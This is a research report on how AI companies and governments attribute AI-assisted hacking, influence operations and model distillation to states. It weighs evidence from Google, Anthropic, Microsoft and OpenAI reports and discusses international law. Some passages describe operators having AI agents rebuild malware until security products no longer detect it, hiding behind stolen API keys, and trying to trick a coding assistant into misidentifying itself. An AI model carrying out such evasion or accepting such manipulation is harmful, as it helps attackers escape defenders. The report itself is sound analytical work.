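| May 2026 | APT45 | Among clusters associated with China and North Korea | Thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws |
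| May 2026 | APT27 | China-nexus | Building software to manage a network that hides where traffic comes from |

Google switches, with little explanation, between calling groups "China-based", which is a claim about where they are, and "government-backed", which is a claim about whom they serve. In February, it introduced a passage on "state-sponsored actors" but described the first groups in it, APT31 and UNC795, only as based in China. Google also rarely explains why it matched an account to a group. Older research on each group gives reasons to think that the group exists and serves a state, but not that it used the account in question.

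Google's best-explained match is in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). TEMP.Zagros, better known as MuddyWater, asked Gemini for help with a script that received encrypted commands. The script contained the address of the group's control server and the encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. Such a slip is about as strong as attribution evidence gets, because other hackers are unlikely to have that key, and investigators can check victims' machines for connections to the same server.

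In the same edition, Google described malware that APT28 had used against Ukraine, which fetched its commands from a language model while it ran. The model was an open Chinese one, reached through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so no Gemini account was involved. Google thought the malware probably used stolen access tokens. If so, the host's records would have pointed to the tokens' owners rather than to APT28. Investigators had to rely on the malware itself, which Ukraine's computer emergency team had also reported on.

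The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* contains the clearest link between an AI account and a real operation. UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and shortly afterwards Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of them, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. Google said it didn't know who was behind UNC6418. It placed another group, Temp.HEX, in China, but had a looser link between that group's Gemini use and an attack. Temp.HEX gathered details on people in Pakistan and later included "similar" targets there in a campaign. Many intelligence services are interested in Pakistan, so similar targets are weaker evidence than identical email addresses.

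By the May edition, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google could sometimes tell that attackers had used AI even when it had no account records. It found an attack program, written by criminals, that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google didn't think Gemini had been involved but had "high confidence" that some model had. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw. Investigators would need evidence of this kind if a state ran a model on its own machines. But such evidence supports only the second link, that an AI did the work. It doesn't show who gave the instructions, and a person can remove some of it by deleting the notes.

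### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

A Russian case that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 is the closest to a conventional state attribution in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The operators used Claude to build and run spying tools. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators were particularly interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system.

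That figure includes organizations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks, so the number of victims may be lower. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a Russian espionage group also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear. It names no operator but gives the online handle of one, JackPoterz, a Russian speaker whose methods and targets it finds consistent with espionage connected to the Russian state. Evidence that is consistent with this attribution could also fit other explanations. Some of the targets fit the attribution less well. The group also broke into a North African government technology authority and took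 more than 300,000 national identity records, which have no obvious connection with the war in Ukraine. A foreign intelligence service might still want such records, but a criminal might also take them to sell.

Anthropic published indicators of compromise and malware names for GTG-20006, which it had declined to do for GTG-1002. Outsiders can therefore compare its account with the one Microsoft (2026) had published on 31 July. Microsoft described a campaign it named CaptiveCrunch, which targeted the Wi-Fi networks of hotels and similar venues in several countries. The hackers redirected guests' traffic to fake sign-in pages or offered them fake software updates that contained malware. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and noted that Microsoft's report described the same method.

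The two accounts also agree on smaller details. Both describe malware that stops the victim's machine from receiving security updates. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found one that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and received commands from a control panel called CloudSync Console. The hackers presumably chose the name because it sounds dull, and others could have chosen it for the same reason. Combined with the hotels and the fake updates, though, the matching name makes it improbable that the accounts describe two unrelated teams.

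Microsoft attributed CaptiveCrunch to a cluster it calls Storm-2945 and assessed that the cluster was part of Midnight Blizzard. Its reasons were technical similarities to another cluster it had already assigned to Midnight Blizzard, a shared way of extracting email, approaches to victims through messaging apps, and similar victims. Microsoft cites the American and British governments for the attribution of Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

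Linking the Claude accounts to the Russian state therefore depends on findings from several parties. Anthropic used its records to connect the accounts to an operation and to a Russian speaker using the handle JackPoterz. Microsoft connected the operation to Midnight Blizzard based on resemblance. The US and UK governments publicly connected Midnight Blizzard to the SVR in April 2021 over the SolarWinds intrusions, five years before the hotel campaign. Their judgment is about the group, and nothing either company has published shows that the SVR employed JackPoterz or ordered this campaign.

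The gap matters legally because Russia would be responsible for what an SVR officer did on duty, but for what a contractor did only if the service had instructed or controlled him.

### GTG-10007 and the students in Hunan

In the case it calls GTG-10007, Anthropic came much closer to identifying the operators, but no closer to linking them to a government. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another, QiAnXin.

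The undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions, and ran a research program to find unknown flaws in security products. One of the program's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Copies of Claude divided the work among themselves, kept notes between sessions and kept working while the undergraduates were away.

Some of this looks like the work of a state. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule and collected public material on military doctrine, regional defense and policy, including documents from American military and government websites. Another program summarized and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report and delivered them to a portal. Anthropic judged the collection "aligned with state intelligence priorities" and calls the whole operation espionage.

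But when the operators took over from their automated tools and worked inside a victim's network themselves, Anthropic says, the victims were exclusively in China. A foreign intelligence service would hardly organize its work like that. China's police and security agencies do operate at home, so domestic victims don't rule out every part of the state. They fit at least as well with students who were practicing on whatever was nearby, or making money from it. (Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved the names, phone numbers and home addresses of citizens from a Southeast Asian government agency. It doesn't reconcile this with the domestic pattern. Perhaps the automated tools fetched those records on their own.)

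The evidence of a link to a state goes no further than the portal. Anthropic doesn't say who read the digests, whether anyone paid for them or who chose the topics. If the reader was an official who had ordered them, the students were arguably working on a state's instructions, at least for the collection. But they may instead have been building a portfolio for job interviews, or collecting material they hoped to sell. There is a market for such material. American prosecutors alleged in March 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then offered the data to state agencies. A seller like that would also gather material that interests a government, so the choice of topics doesn't show whether the students were following orders or hoping to find a buyer.

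Knowing people's names and courses of study therefore helped less in establishing the fourth link than one might expect. The public has only a nickname in the Russian case, but the attribution to the state is more complete because other investigators had already connected the group to the SVR. Nobody has connected the students to an older group. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* oversimplifies the students' case by tracing the operation to two people, when Anthropic had identified only two of several operators.

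### When skill stops being a clue

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 implied that an operation's scale was becoming a poor sign of state backing. The company now considers sophistication in general an unreliable sign. Its main examples are the Russian group, several criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Anthropic estimates that campaigns of this size would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

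High skill is a weaker clue to state involvement because other attackers have improved, while states are as sophisticated as before. If 80 percent of state operations and only 10 percent of others show high skill, seeing it raises a 10 percent suspicion of state involvement to 47 percent. If AI lifts the second figure to 60 percent, the ratio between the two falls from 8 to about 1.3, and the same skill raises the suspicion only to about 13 percent. These numbers are again invented, and Anthropic hasn't measured the real ones. It chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they show that a single person can now work at this level but not how many do.

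Crude work still gives some evidence about who made it. In February, Google inferred from clumsy habits in one experimental program that it probably came from a single developer or a small group. Even that inference is risky when a state has a reason to look amateurish.

Other clues are becoming less useful for related reasons. Google notes that defenders have long looked for bad grammar and cultural mistakes in phishing messages, which language models can now largely remove. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report used publicly available attack software, which doesn't help identify them because anyone can download it. Whenever a security product recognized GTG-20006's malware, the group had AI agents rebuild it until the product no longer recognized it. File signatures from such a group, and the published indicators based on them, go out of date quickly.

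Anthropic suggests that intent, more than skill, now distinguishes state hackers from the rest. That may be right, but investigators have to infer intent from the choice of targets and what happens to the stolen data, and both can be ambiguous, as with GTG-10007. Account records help because operators often tell the model what they want and why. But operators also lie to the model, as the people behind GTG-1002 did when they claimed to be testing defenses.

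### Stolen keys

Account matching also works only if an account's owner is the one using it, or if investigators can tell when someone else is. Companies that build products on an AI model connect to it with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to the provider. Anyone who copies the key can use the model, and the provider bills the customer.

Anthropic says a thief can sell such a key, use it for free computing power, or use it as cover, since the activity appears under the owner's name. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Hackers connected with ShinyHunters took one victim's key and used it for about three weeks against other organizations. In each of these cases the thieves took the keys from customers without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

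States can do this too, as the probable use of stolen tokens in APT28's malware suggests. Hackers can also get the same result in ways that look legal. Google reported in May that they were buying anonymous access to the best models through middlemen and using software to register new accounts in bulk. An account that lasts only a few days gives investigators few habits to compare. When a middleman passes many customers' requests through one account, it mixes their languages and working hours, and investigators have to work out which prompts belong to which customer.

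Key theft can make an innocent state look guilty of breaching an arms control agreement, and it can also give a guilty state an excuse. Consider again the invented rivals Arland and Besk. Hackers from Besk steal a key from a software firm in Arland's capital and use it to attack a hospital in a third country. The AI company's records show a customer in Arland and a payment from an Arland bank. If the company publishes only the customer's location, Arland looks guilty. But if Arland's own intelligence service ran the attack through a friendly firm's account, Arland could claim that somebody stole the key, which would be plausible because such thefts are common.

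When an operator uses a stolen key, the account is in someone else's name, but the prompts still contain the operator's targets, language and mistakes, as well as any server addresses in scripts the operator pastes in. Anthropic could tell that the activist was one French speaker even though the keys belonged to other people. Sign-up details are therefore weak evidence, but an accuser may still have a good case based on what the operator did. That evidence is much harder to publish, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed.

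### Whether the companies confirm one another

By September 2026 both Microsoft and Anthropic had connected the hotel campaign to Midnight Blizzard. How independent their findings are depends on what each company knew before it heard from the other, and the public record suggests that they were in touch early. In its July report, Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. Six weeks later, Anthropic cited public reporting in support of its own attribution and mentioned Microsoft's report. Anthropic may therefore have supplied evidence for the same conclusion that it later found consistent with its own work. Neither company has said what information it gave the other.

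The overlap does little to weaken the claim that the campaign took place, because Microsoft saw the malware and the traffic, while Anthropic saw the operators at work. Cybernews' *Russian hackers infiltrate hotel, airport WiFis* reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network operator Lumen, also found at least 70 victim addresses and concluded that hackers had probably compromised three companies that manage Wi-Fi for seven of the ten largest American hotel chains. Microsoft and Anthropic also had separate evidence of AI use. Microsoft thought a model might have written one program because its comments were unusually full and consistent, and Anthropic had the prompts.

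The two companies' conclusions about who was behind the campaign mostly rest on one shared judgment. Both rely on the existing definition of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments linked to the SVR. If those governments were wrong about the group, both companies would be wrong too. If the analyst with the eight-to-one clue hears it from both companies and counts it twice, the estimate rises from 47 percent to about 88 percent without any new evidence.

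The American security company ReliaQuest reached a different view before Microsoft published. It reported on 23 July that the hotel campaign's methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to military intelligence, not the SVR. According to SecurityBrief Asia, ReliaQuest did not attribute the campaign because it had found only similar tactics, with no shared infrastructure or other hard technical link. Microsoft acknowledged similarities to an earlier APT28 operation but still assigned the campaign to Midnight Blizzard. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* reports both views and takes them as a sign that Russian services' methods overlap, with no direct link established.

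This disagreement matters little for state responsibility, because both services are organs of the Russian state and Russia would answer for either. It does reduce confidence in the method, since ReliaQuest looked at real tactics and saw a resemblance to what Microsoft considers the wrong group. If one Russian service can be mistaken for another without trying, a third party could presumably imitate either on purpose.

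Agreement between companies would be stronger evidence if each wrote down its conclusions, reasons and confidence level before they exchanged evidence. This would slow them down somewhat, and while an attack is under way they should share what they have. But even when an investigation begins with shared evidence, the companies can record which of them first made each claim and on what grounds. Without such a record, the Russian or Chinese government can point out that every firm involved in the hotel case is American, that several of them were talking to each other, and that the claim linking the hackers to the state relies on statements from two rival governments.

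## Influence operations traced to governments through their use of chatbots

In the hacking cases, investigators struggled most to show that the hackers worked for a state. Influence operations can leave more evidence of this, because running one involves a lot of office work. Operators have to draft plans, instruct writers and report results to whoever is paying, and they now ask chatbots for help with all of this. A social media company usually sees only the finished posts and the accounts that publish them, but an AI company may see the operators' reports to their superiors.

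Anthropic says it can often see an operation while the operators are still building it, but cannot see it after the content is published. It then has to search public sources to find out whether the planned posts appeared. Checking for these posts is easier than checking a claim of espionage, because anyone, including the accused government, can look for a public post.

Operators sometimes reveal their government ties to a chatbot. Anthropic banned three Iranian accounts whose users had disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but told Claude which state propaganda institutions they worked for. In another case, a file of standing instructions named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the work's intended readers, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence". Anthropic has published no comparable evidence about GTG-1002.

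### The plan against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published on 25 February 2026, gives the fullest example. It describes a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI calls "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In mid-October 2025, this user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized the human rights situation in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

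Under the six-part plan, operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, send Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct resentment at American tariffs and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the text. The report included all the parts except the one on Inner Mongolia, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

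The user also asked for edits to reports on a much wider effort that the user called "cyber special operations". One report described 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of fake accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics, many of them aimed at Chinese dissidents. Operators had filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and had published a fake obituary of one activist. According to the user, they once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

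### What OpenAI could check

The status report on Takaichi listed hashtags that the operation had launched, including one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found posts using it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, the earliest from late October. The posts included cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American tariffs, and many of the accounts had been created within the same few days. In November the same cartoons appeared with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag.

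Hardly anyone had seen the hashtag, and the user had proposed the campaign's main themes about two weeks before the posts appeared. This is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge.

Some of the other matches are weaker evidence because someone pretending to be an insider could have read about them. The user described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI recognized its unusual name, but OpenAI had itself exposed that website in May 2024. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the fake obituary in 2023.

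OpenAI does not explain how it established the user's association with law enforcement. The published evidence mostly connects the user's reports to an older network, much as Google and Microsoft match accounts to hacking groups. OpenAI had tied the website to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese network that Meta attributed in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. One X account that attacked Takaichi in November 2025 had spent a few days in January 2025 insulting two targets of earlier campaigns by Chinese public security forces. The US Justice Department had accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of using many of the same tactics.

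The status reports need careful reading because people tend to exaggerate their successes when writing to superiors. The user claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to stop posting, yet three of the named targets still had active accounts at the end of November. The user's less flattering figures, which are more believable, show that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all the claims, particularly those about events offline.

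There is also little evidence of what AI contributed. The posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. One Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user also claimed that teams had experimented with Chinese models on their own machines, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The evidence is therefore stronger for the fourth of the five links in an accusation of breach, which connects the operation to a state, than for the second, that an AI system did the forbidden part. For GTG-1002, the evidence of the AI system's role was stronger than the evidence connecting the operation to a state.

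### How governments and the press responded

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the day after publication that she did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. Japan's government spokesman, Minoru Kihara, called such operations a threat to national security and democracy. But in the remarks reported in Taiwan's Liberty Times by 林 (2026), *中國要用ChatGPT抹黑高市早苗*, he spoke of foreign influence operations in general and said that they occur in every country. He made no political attribution to China in those remarks, even though the target was his own prime minister.

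Japanese newspapers had reported similar campaigns. Nikkei described about 400 accounts with links to China that attacked Takaichi during the parliamentary election of early 2026, and Yomiuri described about 3,000 accounts. Yomiuri's figures came from the Tokyo research group Japan Nexus Intelligence, according to CNA's *Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan influence op*. These findings are valuable because they don't depend on OpenAI's account records, but they concern a later campaign, so they support the general pattern more than the particular claim about October.

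News outlets stated the attribution more firmly than OpenAI had. Jiji Press's *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* describes the "individual associated with" law enforcement as a "Chinese law enforcement official", and CNA also refers to an official. The change matters legally because, if the person was an officer on duty, the accuser does not have to prove that the state instructed or controlled them.

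### The radio station in Bangui

Anthropic made a stronger claim about an operation in the Central African Republic, which it calls GTG-04001. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude every day to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station founded and funded by the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The broadcasts sounded like Central African journalism but included pro-Russian and anti-French talking points.

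According to the records, Claude drafted the newsroom's staff contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote criteria for scoring articles and advised the operator on whom to fire. When Claude flagged the scoring as political, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operator also tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants in order to provoke the security forces into acting against them.

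Anthropic began its inquiry after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, outside investigators who study Russian influence in Africa. They also independently confirmed who was involved, which Anthropic could not have done from its own records.

Anthropic links the operation to Russia through Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps. It assesses that the operator was Politology's local media coordinator, and says Politology was "assessed to have come under the control of" Russia's SVR in late 2023. Anthropic doesn't say who made the SVR assessment or why, but it concludes without qualification that the operation was "Russian state-directed".

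That conclusion may well be right. The operator coordinated with the state media outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS, which points to the Russian state even without the evidence about Politology. But the specific claim about the SVR depends entirely on an assessment that readers cannot examine.

### LKM Company and the missing client

In a third case, GTG-54002, Anthropic identified the company behind an operation but did not trace it to a government. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 false news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The agency registered the web addresses within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites on one shared system, which allowed Anthropic to trace them to a single Claude account.

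The sites had no consistent politics. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which suggests that the agency worked for several clients or wanted to be ready to.

Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, and their coverage usually favored the Congolese government. Anthropic calls Congo a heavy focus, but it counted 318 articles on the country, less than 4 percent of the total. Any such client could be the Congolese government, a mining investor, a political party or a wealthy supporter. Anthropic found "no evidence of direction by any government".

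### "Likely originating from China"

OpenAI's later reports make narrower claims. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts "likely originating from China". Like Google's "China-based", that phrase describes only where the users were, although "PRC-linked" in the title could suggest that the Chinese government directed them.

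Members of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons of President Trump and told the model to leave out Xi Jinping. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution, if any, they belonged to. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

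OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centers and because a related set of fake accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Opponents of data centers have reason to worry that a report like this will make their complaints look like part of a Chinese influence operation. OpenAI acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and that the public was already concerned about energy prices.

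OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) also leaves a gap between locating accounts in a country and attributing them to its government. It first describes the accounts as "originating in Russia" and later says they "very likely originated" there. The users promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. One article called Germany's former governing "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

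A slip like that is good evidence that the author speaks a Slavic language, but it doesn't show who employs them. OpenAI names no Russian state body, and it could not determine how the users in Russia were connected with a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

### How far the messages traveled

Both companies rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, argues that outsiders can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. They often don't know what it was meant to achieve, and many other things affect public opinion at the same time. They can, however, see whether a message spreads beyond the place where the operators planted it. The scale has six categories:

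1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An operation can rise and fall on the scale. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic Party and leaked them through an invented hacker. The leak reached journalists and then WikiLeaks, and it finally led the party's chair to resign.

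The table gives the companies' ratings alongside their claims about who was responsible.

| Operation | Stated link to a government | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | User "associated with Chinese law enforcement" | No rating |
| Radio Lengo Songo | "Russian state-directed" | Four |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE officials, with high confidence | Three |
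| LKM Company | No evidence of direction by any government | Two |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a private firm with provincial government clients | One |
| Tech and Tariffs | Aligned with the Communist Party's interests; institution unknown | One |
| International Burke Institute | None named | Three, lower end |

The campaign against Takaichi would probably be Category Two by Nimmo's definitions, since it used several platforms and reached almost nobody. Its most popular YouTube video had four views. Nimmo used Spamouflage itself as an example of Category Two in 2020. The ratings involve some judgment. OpenAI seems to put both June campaigns in Category One, though it says the first posted on several platforms.

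A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. In February OpenAI gave a low Category Four to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina because regional news sites had carried some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. The Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, got a Category Three because no mainstream outlet had picked up the content.

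The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it works for campaigns meant to go viral, but not for those that can succeed without wide exposure. In the Chinese harassment of dissidents, for example, an operator posing as an immigration official can succeed by frightening a single person into silence.

A treaty could still use the scale to set a threshold, for instance by counting only operations in Category Four or above as breaches. Outsiders could check most ratings from public evidence. But a state could then run as many unsuccessful campaigns as it liked, and newspapers in the target country could push an operation over the threshold by writing about it.

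### Whether any red line forbids this

None of these operations clearly crosses a proposed AI red line. The closest red line is the *Global Call*'s example on superhuman persuasion, but neither company measured how persuasive its model's output was, and most of these campaigns reached few people. The Bangui station had a real audience, but it used Claude mainly for editing and office management.

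An accuser would have to rely on existing law, chiefly the customary rule that forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. To breach that rule, an act must concern something the target state is entitled to decide for itself, and it must be coercive. Elections clearly meet the first condition, according to *Prohibition of intervention*, published by the CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn. Coercion is harder to establish because states have never agreed on a definition. The test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is whether the act could compel a state to do something it otherwise would not do, or to refrain from something it otherwise would.

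Coercion also separates unlawful intervention from mere interference, which is not unlawful in itself, as the Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* explains. Arland coerces Besk if it threatens to cut off Besk's gas unless Besk changes a law, but not if its ambassador writes an article in favor of the change. If Arland publishes the article under the name of an invented citizen of Besk, the case falls somewhere in between, because Besk's voters can still make up their own minds but Arland has deceived them about who wrote it.

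Lipovský's *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (2024) finds that legal writers differ significantly over whether the principle of non-intervention suits election influence campaigns like these. Steven Wheatley's *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle* (2020) takes a broad view, arguing that false news meant to change how people vote is always coercive because its purpose is to get the target state to do something it would not otherwise do. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, also wants the principle to cover covert deception.

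How much an operation's reach matters depends on how coercion is defined. A video with four views is hardly a breach if coercion depends on what the operation could bring about, but it may be one if coercion depends on the operation's purpose. An internal plan from the account records would then be the most important evidence, so Wheatley's view would make AI companies' records much more useful to an accuser. That view would also cover a great deal of what governments do to each other, which may be why states have not settled on it.

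The operation in Bangui produced content that supported the Central African government, and the operator prepared some of it for the president's spokesperson. If the government welcomed the help, it's difficult to argue that Russia coerced the state, even if the operation treated the opposition and the public badly.

Some of the conduct in the Chinese status reports may be easier to classify legally. The Dutch government's position, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, treats usurping another state's governmental functions as an element of a violation of sovereignty, though it concedes that the precise meaning is open to debate. Impersonating an American immigration officer to silence someone in the United States looks rather like such a usurpation, but OpenAI has only the user's word that it happened. OpenAI could verify the hashtags, but they are much less likely to be unlawful.

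### Influence for hire

Many governments would rather pay for an influence operation than run one themselves, and private firms are willing to sell them one. Rybar's ChatGPT user drafted offers to unnamed clients for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. A technology company in Istanbul sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for manipulating elections in Malaysia. One request, for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister, could have come from his office, his party or a supporter.

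A government, whether national or provincial, remains legally responsible for a campaign it hires a firm to run, because the firm acts on the state's instructions. An order for a particular campaign is better evidence of instruction than the loose retainer that often connects hackers with an intelligence service.

It is hard to show that a government ordered a particular campaign. A firm's prompts may show what it wrote and for which audience without showing who paid, and a firm with several clients can use the same sites and fake accounts for all of them. Tracing the whole network to LKM therefore did not prove that any particular customer was involved. Even when investigators know a firm's clients, they have to establish which client ordered which campaign. The company behind Data Center Bandwagon apparently worked for provincial governments, but OpenAI has not shown that any of them ordered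 a campaign about American electricity bills. The staff might have been practicing, or building an audience to sell later.

An agreement between states could avoid part of this problem by requiring each government to stop firms on its territory from running covert political campaigns abroad. Under such a rule, Anthropic's evidence about LKM would be enough to raise the matter with France. French authorities, unlike Anthropic, could compel the agency to hand over its contracts and invoices. China and Russia could do the same with their own firms, but an accuser would have to trust them to report their findings honestly.

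## The US agencies' accusation of September 2026 over copied AI models

In the hacking and propaganda cases, companies made the accusations and governments mostly avoided repeating them. But on 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The agencies also thought that the Chinese government probably knew. Most proposed red lines address different conduct, since the American models were copied rather than used in an attack. Still, the case suggests how much evidence a government will publish for an accusation about AI, and how cautiously it will word its claims about another state.

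### What the agencies alleged

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The answers are more useful if they include the original model's reasoning, which Google and Anthropic normally summarize before customers see it.

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

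To get around regional restrictions, the companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", a gray market of middlemen who hide where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another, and the companies checked the answers for signs that the provider had deliberately made them worse.

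The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

### The evidence they published

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list dates, source models and the skills the companies were after, but they don't explain how they know. The one footnote in these passages cites DeepSeek's own technical report. The agencies also list warning signs, such as accounts that run day and night or new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Providers can use these signs to find distillers, but many heavy users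 would show some of them, and none points to a particular company.

Some details of the accusation are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions and been careless about the dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt, so using it did not necessarily break any rule. These are small points, but readers who can't see the underlying evidence have little else to help them judge how careful the agencies were.

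### What the companies had counted

The companies had been complaining for some time. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures and, unlike the agencies, broke them down by company. The daily averages below are those figures divided by the number of days in each period, assuming that "May to July" means all three months.

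| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

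Together these come to about 190 million exchanges with a single American provider, while the agencies say only "millions" for four families of models. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no count for them. Anthropic does not mention StepFun, and the agencies do not list Xiaomi or SenseTime among their six. The agencies may have drawn on other providers' records or on their own sources.

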